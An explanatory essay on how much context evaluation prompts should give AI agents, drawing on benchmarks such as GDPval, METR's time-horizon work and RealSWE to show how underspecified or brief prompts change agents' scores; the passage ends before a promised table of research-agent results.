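# How much context to give AI agents in evaluation prompts

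## What can an evaluation prompt tell an agent, and what can it leave open?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Developers and buyers evaluate how well an agent does a given kind of work by giving it a sample task and judging the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks and scoring rules, which lets people compare agents on the same work.

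Each task begins with a task prompt, the written request that the agent receives, excluding any attached files. The prompt's writer must decide how much to include. A request for a sales report can name the spreadsheet, the formula and the page length, or it can ask only for the report. This choice affects what the score measures, because the agent doesn't have to find out or decide anything that the prompt supplies.

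### From prompt to score

A language model only produces text. The harness is the software that passes it information, runs its tool calls and returns the results, which lets the model open files or send messages. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, therefore treats the agent being tested as the model and harness together. The grader, which can be a set of tests, people or a model, decides whether the result is acceptable. People and models usually grade against a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. The agent's own report of its work counts for little. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader checks the airline's database for the reservation.

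In one task from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 workplace tasks, the agent must collect a résumé and a declaration from each of six people. It must keep the latest valid version of each document, file them, fill in a register and send one reminder to everyone who is still missing a document. A simulated messaging service holds ten messages with eleven attachments, including a late submission and a sample from someone who is not on the list. One participant sends a new résumé that replaces the old one, but the declaration attached to the earlier message remains valid.

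When the agent stops, a program inspects the files, the register and the reminders. It computes

score = g × (0.40a + 0.40b + 0.20c)

where *a* is 1 if the archive and register are right, *b* is 1 if the right people got the right reminder, and *c* is 1 if the delivery is complete. Each is otherwise 0. The factor *g* is normally 1 and falls to 0 if the agent tampered with protected material, disclosed sensitive data or took a prohibited action.

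GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1.00 on this task in the Goose harness and 0.00 in Hermes. In Hermes, the agent downloaded the new résumé but overlooked the declaration, recorded it as missing, and sent a reminder to someone who had nothing left to submit. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, the failure was clearly the agent's oversight, because the instructions asked for the latest file of each type from each person and the agent could see the message.

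### What a prompt can carry

Most tasks are specified less precisely than that one. Suppose a manager wants a note on sales growth, and the folder holds two spreadsheets, a draft and an audited version. The manager could give the agent six kinds of information.

| Kind of information | A line that would supply it |
|---|---|
| Goal and deliverable | "Write a note on how much sales grew last year." |
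| Data sources and tools | "Use the audited spreadsheet." |
| Domain background | "We count an order as a sale once it ships." |
| Method | "Compare full-year totals, net of returns." |
| Limits on what the agent may do | "Do not change the spreadsheets or email anyone." |
| Format | "One page, with the growth figure in the first sentence." |

Two papers sort the same material into broader categories. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses goal, context and constraints, and *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses goal, context, constraints and inputs.

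Any of these can also reach the agent from outside the task prompt, which is only part of the briefing. The briefing is everything the agent receives before starting, including files, examples and background. *AM-Bench* contains a sales task much like the manager's. In its complete version, the request limits the agent to the authoritative source data, and one tool's description identifies that data as what the tool reads. To make the source uncertain, Huang and colleagues had to reword both, because the tool description alone would still have revealed the source. Even then, the tool's name contained the words "primary data", which they acknowledge as a remaining cue. Cutting a sentence from a prompt may therefore leave the agent with the same information.

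### Ambiguity, missing information and open method

A prompt is underspecified if it omits something that affects whether the result is accepted, or states it ambiguously. These are different faults, and a requester's deliberate choice to leave something open can look like either one.

- Ambiguity is a statement with more than one reasonable reading: "Report growth for last year", in a firm whose financial year ends in June.
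- Missing information is a needed fact or instruction that the prompt does not state at all: "Email the note when it is done", with no recipient.
- An open method fixes the question and leaves procedure and assumptions to the agent: "How much of last year's growth came from higher prices?"

Papers define "underspecification" differently. Pu and colleagues use it only for missing information and treat ambiguity separately. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as omitting essential requirements in a way that leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible.

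An ambiguous detail in a prompt may cause more trouble than a missing one. Pu and colleagues saw signs of this when they degraded prompts for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Vague references such as "the file" often led the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, but when they deleted the detail outright, the agent could sometimes tell that it was missing.

A prompt can leave the method open if the requester will accept any sound procedure. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) recommends that tests normally describe the end state and let the agent work out the steps. Bercovich reviews submissions to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and wrote a task that asks the agent to install Windows XP in a virtual machine. The prompt specifies the administrator account, the port for remote viewing and the screen that should be showing at the end. It does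 not mention that the agent will have to rebuild the installation disc with a file that answers every setup question in advance, or watch the virtual disk grow to tell when the installation has finished.

That prompt takes up less than a page, but it counts as a full prompt because it states everything the grader will require. A brief prompt is a version of the same request that omits some of those requirements or states them vaguely. Length is a poor guide to whether a prompt is full or brief.

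Whether a method is open depends on the grader. Suppose the manager's question about prices has three defensible answers, depending on how the analyst treats new products, but the grader accepts only one. The task then has a hidden requirement, one that the grader enforces but the prompt does not state, even if the prompt's wording seems to allow any method.

### Where a needed fact can lie

An agent may still be able to get a fact that the prompt omits. The fact may be in the files or the environment, in general professional knowledge, or only in the requester's head. The agent needs a different ability to use each of these sources, and another to use the prompt itself.

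An agent can learn the facts in a prompt by reading it carefully, but to find facts in the environment it has to realize that a search is worthwhile and then do one. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, build tests around requests such as "Delete old documents to free up space". The user expects the agent to keep active projects and files that have no backup, but never says so. The agent can discover the danger by checking the backup service before it deletes anything. Two independent experts reviewed each scenario to make sure that an agent could discover the unstated requirement and that ordinary users would share it.

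Professional knowledge covers conventions, the standard ways of doing or presenting something in a profession or firm, which insiders rarely state. Models have learned many of them. Yang and colleagues took 60 plausible requirements for three writing tasks, left each one out of some prompts, and checked whether the output met it anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably guess better. The ranking of format above conditional requirements is more likely to still hold than the percentages are, because a habit that suits nearly every document is easier to learn than one that applies in special circumstances. Unless the files show it, a convention peculiar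 to one firm belongs with the facts that only insiders know.

Finally, some facts may be known only to the requester. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests this case by leaving such facts out of both the request and the records. A separate participant, the operator, knows them and answers questions about specific objects. The agent has to find the few facts that would change its decision.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 steps from simulated customer service at a shop and an airline, and traced 10.9% of the uncertainties to the user and 89.1% to the world. A customer who asks for a "later" flight has to explain what "later" means, while the agent can look up the ticket number. Nearly a third of the 89.1% consists of checks on the agent's own work, such as verifying a calculation or the details of a search. Without those steps,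 the user's share rises to about 15%. It may be higher still in other settings, because customer service databases hold most of the relevant facts, while a manager's folder may hold far fewer.

### Why a fact in the requester's head is different

A better agent can fill gaps in a prompt by reading more closely, searching more widely or knowing more about the field, unless the missing fact exists only in someone's mind. If an agent fails to fill any other gap, that is at least some evidence about its ability.

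Suppose two managers send the same request with the same folder. One wants growth as reported and the other wants it with exchange-rate effects removed, but nothing in the request or folder indicates which. An agent that cannot ask has the same information in both cases. If it reports a single figure and chooses growth as reported with probability *p*, it satisfies the first manager with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. Its average success rate is therefore one half, whatever *p* is and however capable the agent. With *m* equally likely and incompatible wishes, the highest possible average is 1/*m*.

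In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a problem underspecified when the known facts leave more than one answer possible. They measure the gap by *k*, the smallest number of unknown facts that would settle the answer in every case. They build families of tasks that start from the same information and differ only in the hidden answer. A model that always guesses the most likely answer will fail most of the tasks in a family, so to do well it has to ask for the missing facts.

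An agent with no one to ask can reasonably state its assumption or give both figures and label them. Whether either earns credit depends on the grader.

Real preferences are rarely equally likely, and an experienced analyst would guess right more often than a novice, so the line between what a professional would know and what only the requester knows is a matter of degree. Pu and colleagues try to quantify this. For each detail they might remove from a prompt, a model estimates its criticality (would the task fail without it?) and its guessability (could the agent infer it?), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. They rank details by criticality × (1 − guessability), so a detail ranks highest when the task depends on it and the agent can't infer it.

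### One request at three levels

The manager's note can now be written out with different amounts of help. Suppose that the draft spreadsheet gives growth of 12% and the audited one 8%. The bare request is:

> Write me a note on last year's sales growth. The figures are in the folder.

The next version adds the background that a junior colleague would have:

> Write me a note on last year's sales growth. It is for the board, who know the business but not the accounts. I have attached the note from the year before. Finance trusts the audited spreadsheet, not the draft.

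And the manager could dictate the work:

> Open the audited spreadsheet. Add up cells B2 to B13 for the year before last and C2 to C13 for last year. Subtract the first total from the second, divide the difference by the first total, and give the result as a percentage to one decimal place. Write one A4 page, with the growth figure in the first sentence and a table of the twelve monthly totals below it.

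A pass on the bare request can show that the agent looked in the folder, saw two versions, preferred the audited one, worked out what "last year" meant and chose a sensible length. The choice of file is fair to test, because the file names and ordinary professional knowledge are enough to settle it. If the files were renamed "sales 3" and "sales final" and any mention of the audit inside them were removed, the same choice would depend on something only the finance department knows, though the prompt would be unchanged. Even with the original files, only the manager knows who will read the note, so if the grader insists on a page fit for the board, a pass is partly luck.

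When the prompt gives the agent the same background the junior would get, a pass shows that the agent can work from the materials people normally get. The agent has to take the definition of the year and the usual length from the old note, do the arithmetic, and explain the result to readers who do not know the accounts. A pass is not evidence that the agent would have chosen the right spreadsheet unaided.

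The dictated version tests whether the agent can open a named file, do a calculation and follow a layout. Office work requires these skills, and agents do fail at them. But the manager has already chosen the source, the comparison and the layout.

Failures, by contrast, are easier to interpret after the dictated request. If the note reports 12% then, the agent did not follow an instruction. After the bare request, the same 12% could mean that the agent never opened the second file, opened both and judged badly, or took the draft for the more recent version. The transcript, the record of the agent's steps, may narrow this down, but someone has to read it.

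Advice to evaluators favors both clear specifications and limited guidance. Anthropic wants everything the grader checks to be clear from the task description, and considers a task sound when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a result. Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, also wants failures to reveal something about the model rather than an underspecified task, but warns against instructions that turn the test into a tutorial. An evaluator can follow both kinds of advice when the end state is easy to describe but hard to reach, as with Windows XP. This is harder with the manager's note, because deciding what a good note would contain is part of what the manager wants done. A fuller prompt makes the agent's failures easier to interpret, but it also removes part of the job from the test.

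## How much would a junior professional be told?

An evaluation writer can decide how much to put in a prompt by imagining giving the same work to a competent junior professional. If the junior would come back with questions, the prompt needs more context. Otherwise, the request and the files should be enough for an agent. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also compares its model Claude to a brilliant new employee who does not know the firm's norms and workflows. It suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who has little background on the task, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague will confuse Claude too.

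"Junior" can mean inexperienced in the work or new to the firm. A recent graduate lacks skill and may need the method explained. A veteran on the first day at a new firm knows the method, but not where the files are, who reads the reports or what the firm counts as a sale. These two people need different prompts, and both need less explanation after a few weeks in the job.

### What comes with a request at work

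Suppose the manager who wants a note on sales growth sends only the two-sentence request to an analyst who joined a month ago. The analyst still has other information to use.

| What the analyst has | What an agent's prompt would need instead |
|---|---|
| Last year's note | "The year runs from July to June. Compare it with the year before." |
| The firm's template | "Use one A4 page, with a summary box at the top." |
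| The house style | "Round percentages to one decimal place." |
| Some knowledge of the reader | "The chair reads only the first paragraph and dislikes pie charts." |
| A colleague at the next desk | Answers to whatever the analyst would have asked |

An agent that receives only the two sentences has none of this. To give it the same information as the analyst, a tester would have to add the right-hand column, which would make the prompt much longer than anything the manager would write. The longer prompt would still make the comparison fairer, because it would add only what the analyst already had.

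Real firms write down much of this background. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) has 65 tasks modelled on the way employees follow company handbooks. Experts adapted the handbooks from real policies, and each is 20 to 124 pages long. A typical one for a personnel department contains contacts, a guide to the chat channels, rules for escalating problems, and a library of templates and default formats. The accompanying requests have a median length of 53 words.

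Other benchmarks reproduce the setting in which a professional would receive a request. *OfficeTown* (2026) gives the agent the materials that the responsible professional had when the work arrived, including personal files and shared resources but no later solutions. These average about 45 files per task. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), the opening message gives the agent its identity, its position and a folder. It doesn't describe the work, but the agent can contact colleagues. Even with so short a prompt, the agent's situation is arguably closer to a new employee's than that of an agent with a page of instructions and nobody to ask.

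An agent may still fail to use the background it gets. One task from Panavas and colleagues is to schedule exit interviews at a fictional university. The rules are in a 41-page procedure that its author has amended by email, and the departing employees have explained when they are free. The calendar starts with 283 events, and a correct agent adds three and changes nothing else. Across all 65 tasks, the best of thirty model configurations passed 36.2% of trials. Grading was strict, and forgiving a single missed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores, so agents often did most of the job and overlooked one rule. An employee who has worked from the same handbook for a month probably knows which rules tend to matter, while the agent first reads it in the middle of the job.

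### Putting the context into the prompt

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, takes the opposite approach and puts the context in the prompt. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published a "gold" subset of 220. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each task, and a reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that someone else in that occupation could complete it with the context provided.

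That check is a version of the junior yardstick in which the imagined worker knows the occupation but not the firm. The prompt has to include whatever this client's accountant would know beyond what any accountant knows. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people at work often have to figure out the context for themselves, and they found that GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the prompts. They also excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people.

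The resulting prompts are long and come with few files. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) compares the gold subset with its own benchmark. For that benchmark, professionals in healthcare and finance wrote requests like those a colleague would send and supplied the files that the recipient would be expected to have.

| Tasks | Mean length of request, in words | Mean number of input files |
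|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB, healthcare | 48.9 | 19.8 |
| DAYJOB, finance (public tasks) | 80.7 | 25.7 |
| GDPval, gold subset | 337.2 | 1.2 |

The briefest healthcare request from Finley and colleagues is a single sentence: "Please draft a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M." In an M&M, or morbidity and mortality meeting, clinicians review cases that went badly. A colleague would know the case and what sort of document to write for the meeting. The agent has to work these out from the files, and reviewers checked that the files were sufficient. In GDPval, by contrast, 43% of the gold tasks have no input file, so their prompts have to include whatever information the files would have provided.

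GDPval's requests alone give the agent several times as much context as DAYJOB's. The gap is smaller if the comparison includes everything the agent receives. But anyone who condenses a folder into a 300-word prompt has already decided which facts matter, while an agent working on a DAYJOB task has to pick them out from among irrelevant and outdated documents. A long prompt can therefore give an agent the same information a junior would get, without the search the junior would have to do.

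### Enough detail for whom?

Patwardhan and colleagues had expert graders rate how specific each prompt was. "Well-specified" meant that the instructions closely matched "real-world expectations of clarity and detail". In the gold subset, 89.07% of tasks were "well-specified", 8.28% "underspecified" and 2.66% "overspecified". The figures for the full set were almost the same, at 89.34%, 8.41% and 2.26%.

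The ratings are good evidence that experienced people found most of the prompts workable, but weaker evidence that juniors would. Someone who has done a job for years can fill a gap in a request without noticing it. One finance professional with more than 20 years' experience praised the tasks as situations that "only someone with years of experience in the field would fully comprehend". A graduate could be confused by a prompt that this person found clear. Juniors would therefore probably call more than 8.28% of the prompts underspecified, but we would have to ask them to find out how many more.

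"Real-world expectations" could mean as much detail as requests in this job normally contain, or as much as a person would need to do the job properly. Raters who used the first meaning and pictured a quick message from a colleague should have found many of these prompts overspecified, because the average one is over four times as long as DAYJOB's finance requests. But raters chose that label for fewer than 3% of tasks. Most of them probably judged whether the detail was sufficient, or pictured a client briefing an outside professional, who would expect a longer brief. Either way, the 89% supports the claim that the prompts contain enough detail, but doesn't show that people at work write requests like these.

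A more direct check would be to give the prompts to real newcomers and see how they fare.

### METR's newcomers

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, pays people to attempt its test tasks and uses their times as a scale. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate it by fitting a curve to each agent's results:

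p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time people take, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*.

The result depends on whose time is used as *t*. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context. They are more like the veteran on the first day than the graduate. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an insider's daily work.

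Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters using five real issues (requests for changes) from one of METR's code repositories. They split one issue into two, making six tasks, and recorded how long the repository's regular maintainers took. They report contractor times for only four of the six.

| Task | Maintainer, minutes | Contractor, minutes | Extra minutes | Ratio | Contractor's score |
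|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 76 | 16.2 | 1.00 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 93 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 64 | 13.8 | 1.00 |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 88 | 18.6 | 0.75 |

A score of 1 means the maintainers could accept the work as it was, 0.75 means it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 means it needed minor changes first. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and in two of the four cases their work was slightly worse.

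Four tasks from one repository are too few to establish a general multiplier. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task, and the maintainers may simply be faster programmers. The ratios also vary more than threefold, while the extra time stays between 64 and 93 minutes, which would fit newcomers needing a roughly fixed amount of time to get to know the code. If a newcomer needs an extra 80 minutes whatever the task, a five-minute fix takes 17 times as long, but a four-hour job takes only a third longer. The data can't test this, because there is no contractor time for the one long task, which took a maintainer nearly four hours. The comparison does support the narrower claim that lack of background can account for most of the time a skilled person spends on small jobs in an unfamiliar codebase.

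Kwa and colleagues also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all models from 2024, on the six tasks. The results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The clearest case is issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, while the contractor took an hour and a half. With a time horizon of about 39 minutes, o1 should usually manage a five-minute task, yet none of the models completed this one in about 30 attempts. Failure is less surprising if the task is 90 minutes long. Still, o1 averaged more than 0.8 on two other tasks that had taken contractors over an hour, so the fit is loose. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the results are "not inconsistent" with the contractors' times.

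The contractors and the models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often did not know the tools and had to find out what DVC was (a program for managing data and the steps that process it). The models knew the tools but had difficulty with the wider context of the codebase. A prompt that suits a human newcomer may therefore explain things an agent already knows, such as DVC, and omit things it needs.

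### Would an insider's background help an agent?

Kwa and colleagues roughly estimate that new hires begin to complete their onboarding and become productive after about a month. People who accept that METR's agents lacked this preparation have drawn opposite conclusions from its absence.

An essay from the research institute Epoch AI, written soon after METR's paper, argues that scores on self-contained tasks overstate how useful agents are where background matters. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models can write plausible ones in seconds, yet people still write their own. To see why, the essay's author looked through some emails they had received. To answer one about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether the author was interested and when they were free. To answer another, it would need to know what two people had said about a project in an earlier conversation.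 Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but capturing the conversations would mean recording much of people's working lives, which would create privacy and security problems.

In a comment on METR's paper, Samuel Albanie used the same gap to predict a sharp rise in time horizons. Staff can see chat threads, emails, plans, priorities and records of earlier work that agents do not get. He called this a "context overhang", meaning information that people do not yet give models but soon will. Using METR's contractor comparison, he estimated that familiarity makes people about ten times as fast on tasks that need background. Models take in text much faster than people do, so he expected them to get most of that benefit, or more, once they had the material. He recognized that much of it is in formats meant for humans and that sharing it creates security risks, but guessed that firms had enough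 money at stake to solve both problems.

Albanie opened a prediction market on the next doubling of time horizons, and it resolved to "yes" after METR tested OpenAI's o3. This is poor evidence for a context overhang, because METR's tasks are self-contained and o3 did better on them without an insider's background knowledge.

The disagreement depends partly on how much of that background exists in writing, which must vary between workplaces, and partly on how much agents improve when they get it, which can be tested. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 87 tasks with and without "skills", packages of procedures, templates and examples that people had written for a whole class of problems. An automated check rejected packages that gave away a task's solution. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations of model and harness improved,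 by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Three of these combinations were also tested writing their own packages first, and did worse than with none, so extra text alone does not explain the gain.

That improvement doubles the odds of success, from about one success for every two failures to about one for every failure. According to Epoch AI, a fourfold change in the odds on METR's curve corresponds to roughly a fourfold change in task length. If the same curve held for these tasks, the packages would roughly double the time horizon. This is a crude conversion between different sets of tasks, but the result is well short of tenfold.

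Software repositories provide evidence on the other side. Many now contain a file of background for coding agents, with an overview of the project and its conventions. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 repositories. Files written by developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Context files in general raised costs by over 20%. But many of the original requests were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues first used a model to rewrite them all as detailed specifications, which left fewer gaps for the background to fill. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit in three repositories, though its data could not rule out a gain of about 10 percentage points.

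These findings are compatible if background helps mainly when it contains know-how that the agent lacks and the prompt doesn't already supply. An overview of code that the agent can read would then add little. None of these experiments used the raw emails and chat threads that Albanie had in mind, which would be harder to use than an expert's tidy instructions. Models have had trouble even with prepared material. In *CL-bench* (2026), the context contained the new knowledge each task required, but the best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of the tasks. Newer models are stronger, but Panavas and colleagues found in July 2026 that missed rules were still common.

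### Does it help to have worked with the user before?

A junior also learns from earlier jobs for the same person. In *π-BENCH* (2026), researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions tested whether agents do too. They created five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, and gave each one 20 sessions with the agent, for 100 tasks in all. Every session opens with a short request that leaves out some of what the user wants, such as a file format the user and agent settled on in an earlier session.

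The agent gets credit for proactivity if it satisfies a wish without being told or asks a question that leads the simulated user to reveal it. If it does neither, the user eventually states the wish. The proactivity score is the share of wishes for which the agent gets credit. A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items that the work satisfies.

The researchers then reran the last task in each group of closely linked sessions without the earlier sessions. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell from 78.5% to 64.9%, DeepSeek V3.2's from 61.9% to 52.1%, and MiniMax M2.7's from 64.8% to 59.7%. The average drop was 9.5 points, while completeness fell by only 2.5 points.

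Completeness held up at least partly because the user supplied any wishes the agent had missed. In a test with a single prompt and no replies, the user could not have done this, and the work would probably have suffered more. But the researchers picked tasks that depended on earlier sessions, so the effect would be smaller for the average task. Even without the history, GPT-5.4 inferred or asked about nearly two-thirds of the wishes.

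Earlier sessions therefore help an agent in some of the ways a month in the job helps the analyst, at least with these three models. They mostly save the user from explaining the same preferences again. The same request may be detailed enough in the twentieth session but too brief in the first.

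## How far do scores fall when prompts are as brief as those people write?

To measure how much brevity lowers scores, an experimenter can give an agent the same task with a full prompt and with a brief one, then grade both results against the same standard. The comparison is informative only if the brief prompt leaves out what people actually leave out, because removing a fact the task depends on can make any agent fail.

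### A shorter professional brief

Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's long prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models process. They left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem, and the detailed format of the result. Expert graders judged GPT-5's work to be worse with the shorter prompts, and GPT-5 mainly had difficulty working out the context.

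It's hard to say how much worse the agents did. The result appears only in a chart and comes from an earlier version of the task set, so it can't be compared directly with GDPval's published scores. Patwardhan and colleagues also removed all three kinds of detail together, so we can't tell whether most of the fall came from agents using the wrong data or from agents laying out the right data badly.

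The comparison also put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because GDPval's graders compare an agent's work with that of a professional who had the full context the short prompt omitted. If a second professional had worked from the short prompt, we would know how much of GPT-5's drop in score a person would share.

Even the short prompts were probably well over the average length of a DAYJOB request. At 42% of the average length of the published gold prompts, they would be about 140 words long.

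### What developers leave out

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding-agent sessions, including what people typed, from open-source developers who agreed to share them. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used these sessions to rewrite tasks from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. In these tasks, an agent receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The descriptions come from issues that report a bug or request a feature.

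Kim and colleagues took the first message of each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or help with a bug. A model or a tool had written more than half of these in the user's place. Removing them and a few others left 718 real requests. GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of these requests and of 1,229 SWE-bench descriptions into fields.

| Field | Real requests that include it | SWE-bench descriptions that include it |
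|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: desired behavior | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fix: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature request: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature request: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Almost every real request from developers stated the problem, but 88% included nothing else, apart from occasional details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the SWE-bench descriptions were that sparse.

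To make the brief prompts, Kim and colleagues divided each SWE-bench description into the same fields. They kept the problem statement and, in roughly a quarter of cases, the additional information, to match the proportions in the real requests. GPT-5.4 then rephrased the remaining text in the casual, imperative style that most of the developers used. One rewritten prompt is just "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." Others are much longer, partly because the rewrites kept code and error messages. The rewritten prompts average 1,417 characters, compared with 1,427 for the real requests.

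The method needs every field of the description to be filled in. 101 bug reports lacked only the environment, so Kim and colleagues filled it in from the software that came with the task. After quality checks they had 381 tasks, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

### How far the coding scores fell

Kim and colleagues ran seven models in the same simple harness, three times on each version of each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the changes in percentage points, which they calculated from the unrounded percentages.

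| Model | Original | Brief | Change | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
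| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse with the brief prompts. Scores fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, so the models lost about one in seven of their earlier successes. Huang and colleagues, who deliberately removed details that their tasks needed, measured much larger falls.

The agents did little extra work to make up for the missing information. Six of the seven models cost more with brief prompts, by an average of 6.2%, and took 1.8% more steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, went from 42.6 steps to 44.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost slightly less and took slightly fewer steps. Kim and colleagues interpret the increases as extra exploration, but if so, the agents explored only slightly more.

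The order of the models also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. With brief prompts, only half a point separates the two, which is too little to justify choosing one over the other. The evidence that the gap between them changed is stronger (p = 0.040), although Kim and colleagues chose this pair from many possible ones.

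### Most of the loss came from one omission

Brief prompts differ from the originals in both style and content. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues first had four models work from casual rewrites that kept all the information. The average score did not change for bug fixes and fell 1.8 points for feature requests, and none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. They then removed the fields one at a time.

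For bug fixes, deleting the additional information, the environment and the reproduction steps lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Deleting the desired behavior as well lowered it by another 8.0 points, about four-fifths of the total loss. If a developer writes only that the server crashes on empty input, the agent could make it return an empty result or reject the input with a clear error, but the tests may accept only one of these.

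A feature request already describes the desired behavior, which probably explains the smaller fall. The motivation was the most useful addition, but its effect was less certain. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, with DeepSeek V4 Flash losing 7.1 and the other three models losing between 1.8 and 2.8. One test of the average effect gave p = 0.076, slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

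When developers add detail to a bug report, they often choose the less useful kind. Success rates were 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when reports gave the problem and the desired behavior than when they gave the problem and additional information, but developers supplied additional information five times as often as the desired behavior.

### Would the fall be the same in practice?

The experiment probably exaggerates the fall. Kim and colleagues needed descriptions with every field, so they chose tasks with more information to remove than usual. About a quarter of ordinary SWE-bench bug reports already omit the desired behavior. Some of the chosen tasks also came with written requirements for the behavior that the tests check. Kim and colleagues merged these into the description before shortening it, so some brief prompts may leave out requirements that the agent is tested on.

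Memorized solutions would have the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks in one of the two benchmarks Kim and colleagues used. A model that has seen a task in training may already know what a brief prompt omits, an advantage it would not have on a private codebase.

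Kim and colleagues didn't test the strongest models available, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. A stronger model might guess the desired behavior more often, but there is little sign of this among the seven models they tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best, lost 15% of its successes, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, lost 12%. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has scores for newer models on ambiguous requests from real sessions. On its CursorBench 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon scored 65.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 61.3%. But these results include no full-prompt scores for the same tasks, so the failures could be due to brief prompts or to difficult tasks.

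The largest difference from ordinary use may be that the agent got only the first message. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted, corrected or otherwise pushed back against the agent in half of all turns. A developer can write a short first message because it's easy to add "no, return an empty list" later. The records also come from early adopters working on public code, who may write differently from other developers.

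Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, had agents attempt 700 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in several steps, with the instructions spread over several messages. This roughly doubled the cost without a stable change in the success rate. RealSWE's 6.4-point drop is therefore best read as the effect of a brief first message with no follow-up.

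### Research questions can lose much more

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found larger falls in scores for deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. They first asked three junior researchers to use one of these agents for two weeks and reword any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first. Usually this was the scope (such as a period or population), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer.

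Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks. They graded each answer against the needs expressed in the original question. These are the average scores of the three agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

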